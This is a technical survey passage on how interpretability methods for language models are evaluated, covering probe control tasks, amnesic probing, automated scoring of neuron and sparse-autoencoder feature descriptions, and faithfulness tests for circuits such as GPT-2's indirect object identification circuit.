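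Description length also ranked the real and random tags more consistently than accuracy did. Across ten probe designs using these word vectors, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight cases, while description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Voita and Titov also compared a trained ELMo with one whose upper layers were random, on seven linguistic tasks and two layers. The online code was shorter for the trained network in all 14 comparisons, and the version that counts the probe's weights was shorter in 13. Description length is therefore a better measure than accuracy of how readily a probe can extract a property, but it doesn't show whether the network's later layers extract it too.

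### Choosing the right control

Hewitt and Liang attribute success on a control task to the probe itself. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this in *Probing via Prompting* by giving the same probes activations from GPT-2 small and from a copy with random weights. Control accuracy was lower on the random copy, falling from 69.6% to 45.7% for an MLP and from 48.8% to 35.8% for a linear probe, so it depends on the model's activations as well as the probe.

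They also tried a method without a separate probe, training a sequence of input vectors that prompts GPT-2 to output the tag itself. Whether this method looked better than the other two depended on the choice of null control. It had the lowest selectivity, at 19.8 points against 24.4 for the MLP and 40.8 for the linear probe, but it did best on the random-network control. On the random GPT-2 it tagged 13.1% of words correctly, barely above the 12.6% from always guessing the most common tag, while the MLP tagged 47.9% correctly.

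The dependence on the representation was already visible in ELMo. A linear probe's accuracy was 0.6 points lower on the second layer than on the first for the real tags, and 6.0 points lower for the random ones. Selectivity therefore rose by 5.4 points, even though the real tags had become slightly harder to predict. Barez and colleagues present high selectivity as a sign that a representation encodes the property, but selectivity can also be high because individual words are hard to identify from the representation.

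A control has to offer the probe the same shortcut that the real task offers, and random tags for words do that only if the shortcut runs through words. Recent work adapts the idea in several ways:

- *Excess Separability* (2026) uses probes to detect whether a model has trained on benchmark questions, by comparing two sets of questions. It adds a second control to random labels: the strongest classifier that can tell the sets apart from surface differences alone.
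- *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) takes the difference between average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts, without fitting anything to the test data. Capacity is a smaller worry there, and the paper compares its directions with random ones as well as randomising labels.
- *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues that word-based control tasks do not apply to its probes for individual characters, because knowing the word alone gives a probe no basis for an answer. That is convincing only if the test words are new, since a probe could otherwise memorise spellings.

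A probe trained on a chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering, can use position as a shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) saved an activation at every token of these chains. They patched each activation into a run in which the model had to answer the same question immediately, and labelled it "recovering" if the model then answered correctly. For LLaMA 3.1 8B, a linear probe distinguished recovering activations from the others with an average score of 0.84 over 25 tasks. The score is the probability that the probe ranks a random recovering activation above a random failed one, so chance is 0.5.

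Earlier positions recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could score above chance just by identifying an activation's position in the chain. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained two control probes to test for this. They trained the first on a fixed random label for each position, and it scored 0.62. They trained the second on real labels shuffled among activations at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate but not which questions succeeded, and it scored 0.55. The real probe did better than the shuffled-label control in all 50 combinations of task and model, so it was using more than position.

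Neither control holds the token constant. If tokens that state an intermediate result recover the answer more often than connecting words do, a probe could beat both controls by distinguishing the two kinds of token.

### Encoded and used

A probe can easily decode a property from a network that doesn't need it for its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They used only training sentences whose main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They trained comparison networks on the same amount of ordinary data and probed both kinds for tense. For one architecture, the probe's accuracy was 82.8% on the networks trained only on past-tense sentences and 82.9% on the comparison networks, where guessing would give 50%. The probe's training and test data did not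 share the relevant words, so memorising them can't explain the result.

Much of the information came from pretrained word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, the two figures fell to 63.1% and 63.8%. They also built an artificial task in which a network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" into a random half of the strings. It was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this information, which suggests that networks keep irrelevant information when they have spare capacity.

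A researcher can test whether a network uses a property by removing it and seeing whether the network's behaviour changes. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions the probe relied on, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. Then they used the altered activations to run BERT's word prediction. Deleting many directions harms the model regardless of what they encode, so they compared the result with deleting the same number of random directions.

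Elazar and colleagues trained a probe that identified the beginnings of phrases from BERT's representations with 85.1% accuracy, against 59.3% for guessing. Removing this information barely changed BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which was 94.0% before and 94.2% after. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage that removal caused, though six is a small sample. BERT could see the word it had to predict in this experiment. When the researchers hid the word, removing the information about phrase beginnings lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, slightly more than random deletions did, so BERT may make some use of it.

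Removing part-of-speech information seemed to have a very large effect, but the size of the effect depended on the removal method. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment with the original method and two more precise ones, mean projection and LEACE. Mean projection deletes one direction per tag, the difference between the average activation for that tag and the average for all others. LEACE provably removes all linear information about a property. Before any deletion, BERT predicted 94.1% of words correctly.

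| Removal of detailed part-of-speech tags | Directions deleted | Accuracy afterwards | Accuracy after random deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated probes, original experiment | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Repeated probes, 2025 rerun | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| Mean projection | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| LEACE | 45 | 71.0% | 94.0% |

In the rerun, the repeated probes made 765 deletions in a space of 768 dimensions, leaving almost no information of any kind. Random deletions, the method's own control, did even more damage, so the experiment gave no evidence that BERT uses parts of speech. The more precise methods do give such evidence, but they show a loss of 23 to 29 percentage points instead of 82. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues point out that the original method remains popular.

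### Refitting the probe after an ablation

Many studies use a shorter test, in which they delete only the direction that a probe found and measure how much the model's performance drops. They take a large drop as evidence that the model depends on the property, and a drop near zero as evidence that it doesn't. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that neither conclusion follows, because the property is still there after the deletion.

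Jiang trained small networks of several architectures on tasks with a known correct state at every step, such as tracking the depth of nested brackets or whether the number of 1s so far is odd (parity). He then deleted the direction a probe had found in the activations and trained a new probe on the result. Probe accuracy stayed at 100% for bracket depth in a transformer and went from 98.7% to 98.8% for parity in Mamba, a recurrent architecture.

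For example, suppose a network stores a label y twice, as the activation (y, y), and the probe uses the first number. Deleting that number leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can read y perfectly. If the rest of the network also uses the first number, its performance collapses even though y is still available. If it uses the second, its performance doesn't change even though it depends on y. The test therefore measures how much the network's performance depends on one copy of y.

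Jiang then deleted directions repeatedly, as in amnesic probing, and compared the damage with that from deleting the same number of random directions. He measured damage as the share of the model's advantage over guessing that was lost. On parity and a second task, tracking how three objects have been rearranged, single deletions had reduced this advantage by at most 4.9%. Repeated deletion removed between 78% and 98% of it in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, against at most 3.9% for random directions, so the models relied on representations that had looked irrelevant for most of their performance above chance.

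The results were less clear for bracket depth, where deleting 100 of 128 dimensions did heavy damage even when the directions were random. In larger pretrained models, linear probes failed before Jiang's limit on deletions in only 4 of 16 cases. Training a new probe after each ablation takes little compute and shows whether linear information remains, but it can't detect information stored nonlinearly. In one run of Mamba on parity, a new linear probe's accuracy fell to about chance after 23 deletions, yet the model still solved the task.

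## Written descriptions of neurons scored by prediction, from 2021

Some researchers start with a single neuron and ask what it responds to, rather than training a probe to find a chosen property in the activations. A neuron here is one number at a fixed place in the network, such as one of the 768 numbers in BERT's final layer. The usual method was to run the network on many texts, read the ten or so that gave the neuron its highest values, and name the neuron after whatever those texts had in common.

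Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) that the name given to a neuron can depend on the choice of texts. Among Quora questions, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly were about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, they began with a date and described an event. In novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Across four datasets, the neurons that the researchers examined had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each.

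They also ran a control, using random directions (sums of the 768 numbers with random weights) in place of neurons. Annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set contained top sentences or a random selection. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the random selections. A pattern among the top sentences is therefore poor evidence that a neuron has a special role.

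Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest out in any direction tend to resemble each other. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the top group of similar sentences differs between datasets. Some patterns did hold across datasets, but reading a neuron's ten top sentences is a bad way to find them. For 1.9% of the pairs of a neuron and a common word, far more than chance would produce, the word became steadily more or less frequent in all four datasets as the neuron's value rose.

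### The simulation score

Two years later, OpenAI automated the reading and added a score. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in the MLP layers of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. For each neuron, the pipeline works as follows:

1. GPT-4 receives excerpts of text with the neuron's activation at each token and writes a short description, such as "years, specifically four-digit years".
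2. GPT-4 then receives only the description and some other excerpts, and predicts the neuron's activation at each token. This step is called simulation.
3. The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted activations s and the real ones a:

score = average of (a − mean of a)(s − mean of s) / (standard deviation of a × standard deviation of s)

A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly with the real activations, and 0 means that there is no linear relation.

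About 1,700 descriptions (0.6%) scored at least 0.8, which Bills and colleagues took to mean that the description accounts for most of the neuron's top-activating behaviour. OpenAI's announcement, which shares the paper's title, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that the vast majority scored poorly.

Even 0.8 leaves room for large omissions. Suppose that a neuron is active on 100 of 1,000 tokens, always with a value of 1. Seventy of the 100 are years and 30 are chess moves. The description is "years", and the simulator predicts 1 for every year and 0 for everything else. The real activations average 0.1, the predictions average 0.07, and their product also averages 0.07. Then:

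covariance = 0.07 − 0.1 × 0.07 = 0.063

standard deviations = √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3 and √(0.07 × 0.93) ≈ 0.255

score = 0.063 / (0.3 × 0.255) ≈ 0.82

The description omits chess and still scores above 0.8. For a rarely active neuron, the score in cases like this is roughly the square root of the share of activations that the description covers, so covering about two thirds of them is enough to score above 0.8.

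The choice of excerpts can hide the omission altogether. The pipeline calculated each score from ten excerpts, five with the neuron's highest activations and five chosen at random. If years produce slightly higher activations than chess moves, all five top excerpts may contain years. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains a chess move, five random excerpts will include one only about 0.5% of the time. Otherwise, the description "years" can get a perfect score even though it leaves out chess moves.

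### False positives, missed cases and causal effect

Descriptions can also be too broad. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron that is active only on "2000" but is described as "year 2000 and 2001". Half of the description is wrong, but this lowers the score only if "2001" appears in one of the random excerpts.

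To look for such errors directly, the researchers took 300 of the descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. For each one, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each into a sentence. The researchers then checked whether the neuron was active. They also searched a large body of text for strings on which the neuron was active, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the description covered them.

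The neurons were active on 64% of the strings that fit their descriptions (precision), and the descriptions covered 50% of the strings on which the neurons were active (recall). One neuron described as "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". It was also active in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.56. Pairing descriptions with random neurons gave a score of zero, so the descriptions contained information about the neurons.

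Among these 300, descriptions with higher simulation scores were not better, as the correlation between simulation score and F1 was −0.1. But all the simulation scores were between 0.8 and 1, and correlations over such a narrow range are usually weak, so low-scoring descriptions may well be worse.

The flexibility of probes mattered here too. When Huang and colleagues trained a linear probe on 16 neurons with similar descriptions, F1 rose to 0.73, but a probe on 16 random neurons reached 0.69. Most of the first probe's success therefore had little to do with the descriptions.

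Huang and colleagues also used patching to test whether the network uses the neurons as described. For the prompt "The capital of Canada is", they replaced the values of neurons described as responding to locations with values from a run on another country, and checked whether the model named that country's capital. The share of patches that produce the expected output is called interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). On most tasks, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 descriptions had about the same IIA as neurons chosen at random. Neurons described as responding to numbers did better than random ones.

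When Huang and colleagues instead chose neurons whose activations correlated with the relevant words in the test inputs, patching worked far better on every task, so the layers did contain the concepts. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this measure accounted for 80% of the causal effect. That is still hundreds of neurons, and the researchers found no task on which patching a single neuron changed the answer as expected. Part of the failure may therefore come from describing neurons one at a time, which better wording would not fix.

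### Detection and fuzzing

Researchers have since moved much of this work from neurons to the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), models trained to rebuild a network's activations from a few active features out of a large learned dictionary. An SAE can have millions of features, and simulation is expensive at that scale. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, proposed cheaper scores, including two that are now common:

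- For detection, a scoring model receives the description and several whole passages, and decides for each passage whether the feature is active anywhere in it.
- For fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scoring model decides whether the marked tokens fit the description.

The table gives Paulo and colleagues' estimates of the cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each.

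| Score | With Llama 70B | With Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | $18,700 | $219,100 |

The kind of simulation that uses less compute requires the model's probabilities for the tokens in the prompt, which providers of the leading closed models do not supply.

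Guessing gives about 0.5 on both new scores, fuzzing and detection. In one experiment by Paulo and colleagues, the median score was 0.76 for fuzzing and 0.74 for detection, while random descriptions scored 0.51 on both. Random descriptions are a fairly easy control to beat, and features from untrained networks are a harder one.

Detection does not test whether a description identifies the right token, and fuzzing barely tests whether it identifies the right context. One feature, described as "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.90 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection. The scorer could recognise suitable verbs when they were marked, but the description was too vague about context for it to predict which passages would activate the feature. Another feature, described as responding to web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation.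 Fuzzing required the scorer only to distinguish marked addresses from other marked text, while simulation required it to predict which parts of an address activate the feature.

Both scores also depend on the passages in which the feature is inactive. EleutherAI, the research group behind this pipeline, gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but random passages rarely contain "stop", so the scorer has few chances to make a mistake. Paulo and colleagues suggest taking counterexamples from similar features, which would also penalise descriptions that fit several features.

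The choice of active passages also matters. When the explainer model received only the top passages for one feature, it described the feature as the concept of a buffer that separates or protects things. When it received passages from the whole range of activations, its description also included "buff" and the television character Buffy. The broader description scored higher on both fuzzing (0.95 against 0.80) and detection (0.93 against 0.74). Paulo and colleagues point out that scoring on the top passages alone would have hidden the difference.

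### The missing-labels and extra-labels tests

By 2025 the field had many ways to score a description and little basis for choosing between them. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compared 18 metrics, starting with a small example. A "pets" neuron is active on the first three of six images, which show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. For each candidate description, recall is the share of images activating the neuron that fit the description. Precision is the share of images fitting the description that activate the neuron. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of images that both fit the description and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one.

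| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a neuron that responds to pets, recall gives "animal" the same perfect score as "pet", and precision gives "dog" and "cat" that score too. Only intersection over union (IoU) identifies "pet" as the right description. Researchers commonly check a description by showing people the images that activate a neuron most and asking whether the description fits. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this measures only recall, so "animal" would pass.

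They turned the example into two tests that apply to any metric. Each begins with the correct concept for a neuron and a list showing which inputs contain it. The missing-labels test deletes a random half of the positive labels, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds positive labels to random inputs until there are twice as many, which imitates a description that is too broad. The score should fall both times. Oikarinen and colleagues passed a metric if it did so for more than 90% of neurons, both in experiments on real image and language models and in simulations with ideal neurons. The results were:

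- Passed both tests: Pearson correlation on uniformly sampled inputs, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC).
- Failed the extra-labels test: recall, balanced accuracy, AUC (the chance of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one), and correlation on a mix of top and random inputs.
- Failed the missing-labels test: precision, the difference in average activation with and without the concept, and versions of balanced accuracy and AUC that exchange the roles of neuron and description.
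- Failed both: plain accuracy, and Spearman rank correlation with either kind of sampling.
- Inconclusive: WPMI, a score based on mutual information, and a version of AUPRC with the roles exchanged.

Bills and colleagues used mixed sampling. In the experiments, extra labels lowered the correlation for 99.9% of neurons with uniform sampling but for only 60% with mixed sampling, so the formula was sound but the choice of excerpts made it unreliable.

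Most failures came from concepts that occur rarely, and the same problem affects detection. If the scorer receives equal numbers of active and inactive passages, its accuracy is the same as balanced accuracy, one of the failed metrics. Suppose a feature is active in one passage out of 1,000, and its description fits those passages and an equal number of others. Among 100 random inactive passages, the description will wrongly fit 0.1 on average. If the test also includes 100 active passages, a perfect scorer will still be 99.95% accurate, although the description fits twice as many passages as it should.

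Uniform sampling avoids this but requires a large sample for rare features. Finding ten active passages for the feature in the example would mean sampling about 10,000, which is why researchers add top excerpts.

Oikarinen and colleagues also compared the metrics on neurons with a known function, such as those in the final layer of an image classifier, where each neuron represents one class. They measured how well each metric ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones, on a scale from near 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. Uniform correlation scored highest, at 0.88. Correlation with mixed sampling scored 0.66, about the same as recall, at 0.67.

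They present the two tests as necessary but not sufficient for a good metric. A metric passes if a worse description scores lower, even if the worse description still scores high. Correlation passes, for example, although the description that left out chess scored 0.82. All of these metrics compare a description with activations, so none can establish what the network uses a neuron for.

### Variance from the scoring pipeline

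A single score also depends on choices that have nothing to do with the feature. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) rescored SAE features from two language models while changing one part of the pipeline at a time: the body of text, the random draw of example passages, the model that wrote the description, or the wording. For comparison, they also scored three SAE architectures. The table shows how the variance was split among these five sources for Pythia-160M, the smaller model.

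| Score | Body of text | Random draw | Explainer model | Wording | SAE architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38% | 50% | 5% | 4% | 2% |
| Detection | 60% | 20% | 11% | 8% | 1% |
| Fuzzing | 48% | 11% | 11% | 29% | 0% |

For the larger model, Apertus-8B, architecture accounted for 15% of the variance in detection scores and at most 3% of the variance in the other scores. Researchers often use such scores to argue that one SAE architecture is more interpretable than another. If researchers score each architecture on a different body of text or a different sample, the comparison may mostly reflect those differences.

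Some variation between bodies of text is legitimate, because a feature may respond to something that occurs in computer code but not in Wikipedia. That explanation is less convincing for the Pile and C4, which are both general collections of web text. The ten features with the highest simulation scores on one collection overlapped with the top ten on the other less than expected by chance.

For each random draw, van der Ben and colleagues took ten of a feature's 100 top passages, generated a new description and scored it. On Pythia-160M, the average simulation score over all features ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 across five draws. One feature received five almost identical descriptions, with simulation scores from −0.18 to 0.73 and a detection score of 0.65 every time. Since the descriptions hardly changed, the variation in its simulation scores must have come mainly from the evaluation.

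The experiment may exaggerate the instability of simulation scoring as Bills and colleagues ran it. The prompt that van der Ben and colleagues published asks for one predicted activation per text, not one per token, so each correlation is calculated from few numbers. They also used a single scoring model and one layer of each network, with at most 267 features per condition. But detection scoring was also unstable across draws, with a reliability of 0.18 on Pythia-160M and 0.07 on Apertus-8B. Reliability here is the share of variance that comes from stable differences between features, and 0.5 is the usual minimum for moderate reliability. When only the explainer model changed, detection's reliability was 0.75 on Pythia-160M and 0.85 on Apertus-8B.

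Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the scoring over several draws and reporting how well the results agree. More passages and draws would reduce the random error but would not correct a score biased towards broad descriptions.

### Scores as filters

Defenders of these scores can fairly reply that nobody offered them as proof of mechanism. OpenAI stated at the outset that its method explains a neuron only as a function of the input text, not its downstream effects. Bills and colleagues also used a second, interventional score called ablation scoring. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe it as the gold standard of the two in their university class notes, *Automated Interpretability*. Paulo and colleagues recommend the scores that take the least compute for separating bad descriptions from good ones so that researchers can refine them. Even van der Ben and colleagues want to keep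 automated descriptions, since no other method yet covers so many features.

The evidence supports using scores to flag poor descriptions better than it supports stronger uses. Real descriptions clearly beat random ones on average, so it is reasonable to rewrite or set aside a description that scores near chance. Picking the ten most interpretable features from a single run is much harder to justify, because with simulation and detection scoring, the top ten from another draw overlapped with the first about as much as expected by chance.

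A low score can also reflect the wrong kind of description. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words associated with reputation. Its activations follow no simple pattern in the input, and its detection score was only 0.6. They therefore proposed an intervention score, which measures how much easier the description is to guess after reading text the model generated with the feature artificially activated. On average, features with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this measure, so a filter based on fuzzing alone would discard some features whose effects are easy to describe.

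## Circuits that pass faithfulness tests, from 2022

Describing individual neurons and features doesn't explain how the parts of a network work together. Researchers who look for circuits try to explain this for one behaviour at a time. They treat the network as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP layers, with an edge from each component to every later component that reads its output. A circuit is a small part of this graph.

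### The indirect object identification circuit

Wang and colleagues found their circuit in GPT-2 small by working backwards from the output. They used path patching, which changes a head's output only for chosen receivers and leaves the other receivers unaffected. The replacement values came from the three-name sentences that they also used for ablation. For "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the search went as follows:

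1. They patched the direct path from each head to the output. Three heads turned out to raise the right answer strongly. These "name movers" attend to "Mary" and copy it.
2. They patched the paths from earlier heads into the name movers' queries, the vectors that determine where a head attends. Four heads mattered, and their effect is to turn the name movers' attention away from "John".
3. They patched the paths into those four heads and found others that detect the repetition of "John".

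The complete circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. Wang and colleagues did not intervene on the MLP layers in any of these experiments, although the model can't do the task without the MLPs after the first layer.

They then proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. Let F(M) be the model's average logit difference between the right and wrong names, and F(C) the same average when every head outside the circuit C is ablated.

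- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small. It was 0.46, and F(M) was 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87% of the logit difference.
- Completeness: |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small for every set K of components in the circuit.
- Minimality: for every component v, there should be some set K such that removing v as well as K changes the circuit's performance substantially.

Suppose a model contains two identical mechanisms, either of which can do the task alone. A circuit with only one of them is perfectly faithful but incomplete. If K is the mechanism in the circuit, removing K leaves the circuit with nothing, while the model still does the task with the other copy. The example also shows why minimality needs a set K. If the circuit contains both copies, removing a component of one has no effect until the other copy is gone.

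Nobody can check completeness in full, because even 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole groups of heads, and the circuit stayed close to the model. But a greedy search for the worst subset found gaps between the two of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference.

They also tested a simpler circuit that left out the backup heads and the heads that lower the right answer's score. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, so it was better than the full circuit by this criterion alone. Random removals showed that it was less complete.

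The most direct evidence that the circuit explains something came from a prediction. If the model finds the right name by detecting which one is repeated, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. With an extra sentence about Mary, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John lowered the error rate to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found such prompts without the circuit.

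### Errors that cancel

F(C) is an average, so a circuit can be perfectly faithful without matching the model on any prompt. Suppose the network's logit difference is 3 on every prompt, while the circuit's is 6 on half of them and 0 on the rest. Then:

average for the circuit = 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 0 = 3

faithfulness = 3 / 3 = 100%

The circuit has no preference between the two names on half of the prompts, and a preference twice as strong as the network's on the other half. Averaging the absolute error across prompts reveals the problem, since |0 − 3| and |6 − 3| are both 3, as large as the effect the circuit is supposed to explain.

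Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found a milder version of this in the real circuit. The middle half of scores across prompts spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers were in the tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues want researchers to report the worst case as well as the average.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, regard most of this variation as harmless. The score divides the circuit's effect by the model's, so it becomes very large when the model's effect is close to zero. If the model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1, the score is 10,000%, although the two values differ by less than 1. In their experiments, the worst scores tended to occur where the model's own behaviour was weak. This explains the outliers well, but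 it is less convincing for the spread in the middle half of the scores, and it doesn't apply to the worked example, where the model's logit difference is 3 throughout.

### Causal scrubbing

Wang and colleagues' faithfulness test changes nothing inside the circuit, so it can show that certain heads are enough for the task, but not that each head computes what the researcher thinks it does. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) offered a stricter test of both claims.

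The researcher first writes the hypothesis as a graph of variables and assigns each variable to a part of the network. For example, the input might be three numbers. According to the hypothesis, part A computes whether the first number is above 3, part B does the same for the second number, part D computes whether at least one of them is, and part C is irrelevant. The test then works backwards from the output:

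1. Choose a random input, such as (5, 6, 7).
2. For each part in the hypothesis, choose another random input that gives its variable the same value. For part A, (8, 0, 4) is suitable, because 5 and 8 are both above 3.
3. Compute that part's activation from the new input, after applying the same procedure to everything that feeds into it.
4. For parts that are supposedly irrelevant, use activations from any random input.
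5. Repeat this many times and compare the network's average performance with its normal performance.

If the hypothesis is correct, none of these swaps should matter. Redwood Research already had an explanation of how a small transformer checks whether brackets are balanced, and applied the test to it. On a scale where 0% is the loss with shuffled labels and 100% is the network's normal loss, the complete explanation recovered 72%. They also tested the standard account of induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. In a two-layer model, that account recovered only 35%. Adding several pathways to the account raised the figure to 86%.

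A wrong hypothesis can still pass, and Redwood Research described several ways:

- Two features may always occur together in the data. A hypothesis that names the wrong one permits exactly the same swaps, so it gets the same score.
- A network may use a rule of thumb and have other components that suppress it when it doesn't apply. On data where the rule always applies, the suppression only does harm. A hypothesis that ignores it makes the network look better, which can hide the loss from ignoring something useful.
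- Swapping two correlated activations independently can reduce noise. If two error terms are always equal and each has variance 1, their sum has variance 4. Sampled independently, their sum has variance 2, so the scrubbed network is less noisy than the real one.

The last two are again errors that cancel. Redwood Research suggested letting an adversary add true details to a hypothesis to see whether the score changes, but had not solved all the problems with this idea.

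Few researchers adopted causal scrubbing, although some used it successfully on very small models. Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop it, later called it by far the most reasonable metric of its kind. He thought others avoided it partly because it is awkward to implement and partly because "it makes your explanations look bad". His team's results on indirect object identification were mediocre, and its experience with the method was part of why it stopped working on interpretability. Shlegeris now recommends judging methods that use a model's internals by how well they perform on practical tasks.

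### The choice of ablation

Most researchers kept to simpler faithfulness scores, which depend heavily on how the rest of the network is ablated. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. They then kept Wang and colleagues' circuit fixed and varied the test:

- Ablating individual edges instead of whole heads raised the score. With edges and specific token positions, which best match the circuit that Wang and colleagues described, the median was well above 100%.
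- Replacing activations with those from another prompt (resampling) gave lower scores than replacing them with an average.
- Ablating at every token position, instead of only at those outside the circuit, lowered the score.
- Calculating the average activation from more prompts raised the score.

A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2.25 / 2.5 = 90%. Averaging the percentages for the two prompts gives (75% + 150%) / 2 = 112.5%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, and the other order would give their circuit a substantially higher score.

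*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that a circuit's accuracy rose by up to 85 percentage points when the test kept every outgoing edge of its components, not just the edges that the search selected. A researcher who reports the higher figure has tested a much larger circuit than the one their paper describes.

There is often no single correct ablation, because the choice is part of the claim being tested. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its edges carries only the characters' positions, which are the same for every input. Setting this edge to zero destroys that information, so the edge belongs to the circuit under zero ablation. Resampling replaces the edge's value with its value on another input, which is identical, so the edge can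 be left out. An earlier study ran three search methods with resampling but scored them against the zero-ablation circuit, so they appeared to miss part of it. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation for the search and the reference circuit, all three methods scored perfectly.

In indirect object identification, mean ablation tests only how the model chooses between names, because it leaves in place the mechanisms that make the model output a name at all. Zero ablation tests those mechanisms as well.

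### Many circuits for one behaviour

Requiring a circuit to be small might seem to leave only one candidate, but this depends on what "minimal" means. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the example of a network with two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components. Its output is the XOR of all six, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1:

v₁ = x₂

v₂ = v₃ = x₁

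v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂

v₆ = x₂ XOR x₂ = 0

v₂ and v₃ cancel each other out, as do v₄ and v₅, so the output always equals x₂. The circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃} is faithful, and removing any one of its components makes it unfaithful. A search that removes one component at a time would stop at this circuit, although v₁ alone is also faithful.

The circuit {v₂, v₄} is also faithful, because x₁ XOR (x₁ XOR x₂) = x₂, and it needs both components. It shares no components with {v₁}, which copies x₂ directly instead of computing it. The two circuits give the same output on every possible input, so no test of their outputs can distinguish them. A preference for the smallest circuit selects {v₁}, but this is a rule for choosing between explanations, not evidence about the network, which runs all six components.

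Some published circuits aren't minimal even in a weaker sense. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) applied statistical tests to six circuits. For two, removing 20% of the edges made little difference to how well they approximated the model.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined whether explanations are unique, using networks small enough to check every candidate. For the same network, many different circuits met the usual criteria, as did different interpretations of what a circuit computes and different ways of matching an algorithm to the network's internal states.

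In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in GPT-2. They used a method that learns which edges to keep, and added a penalty for reusing edges from a circuit they had already found. For indirect object identification, this produced two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on every prompt. The circuits shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of their combined edges. Chen and colleagues describe this overlap as close to chance, though two random selections of these sizes would share about 46 edges, roughly half as many.

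As they searched for more circuits, up to 20, fewer and fewer edges were common to all of them. They found a three-edge circuit, and after excluding any one of its edges they could still find another good circuit. They conclude that a model carries out such a task in a distributed way, and that a discovered circuit is one of many valid realisations.

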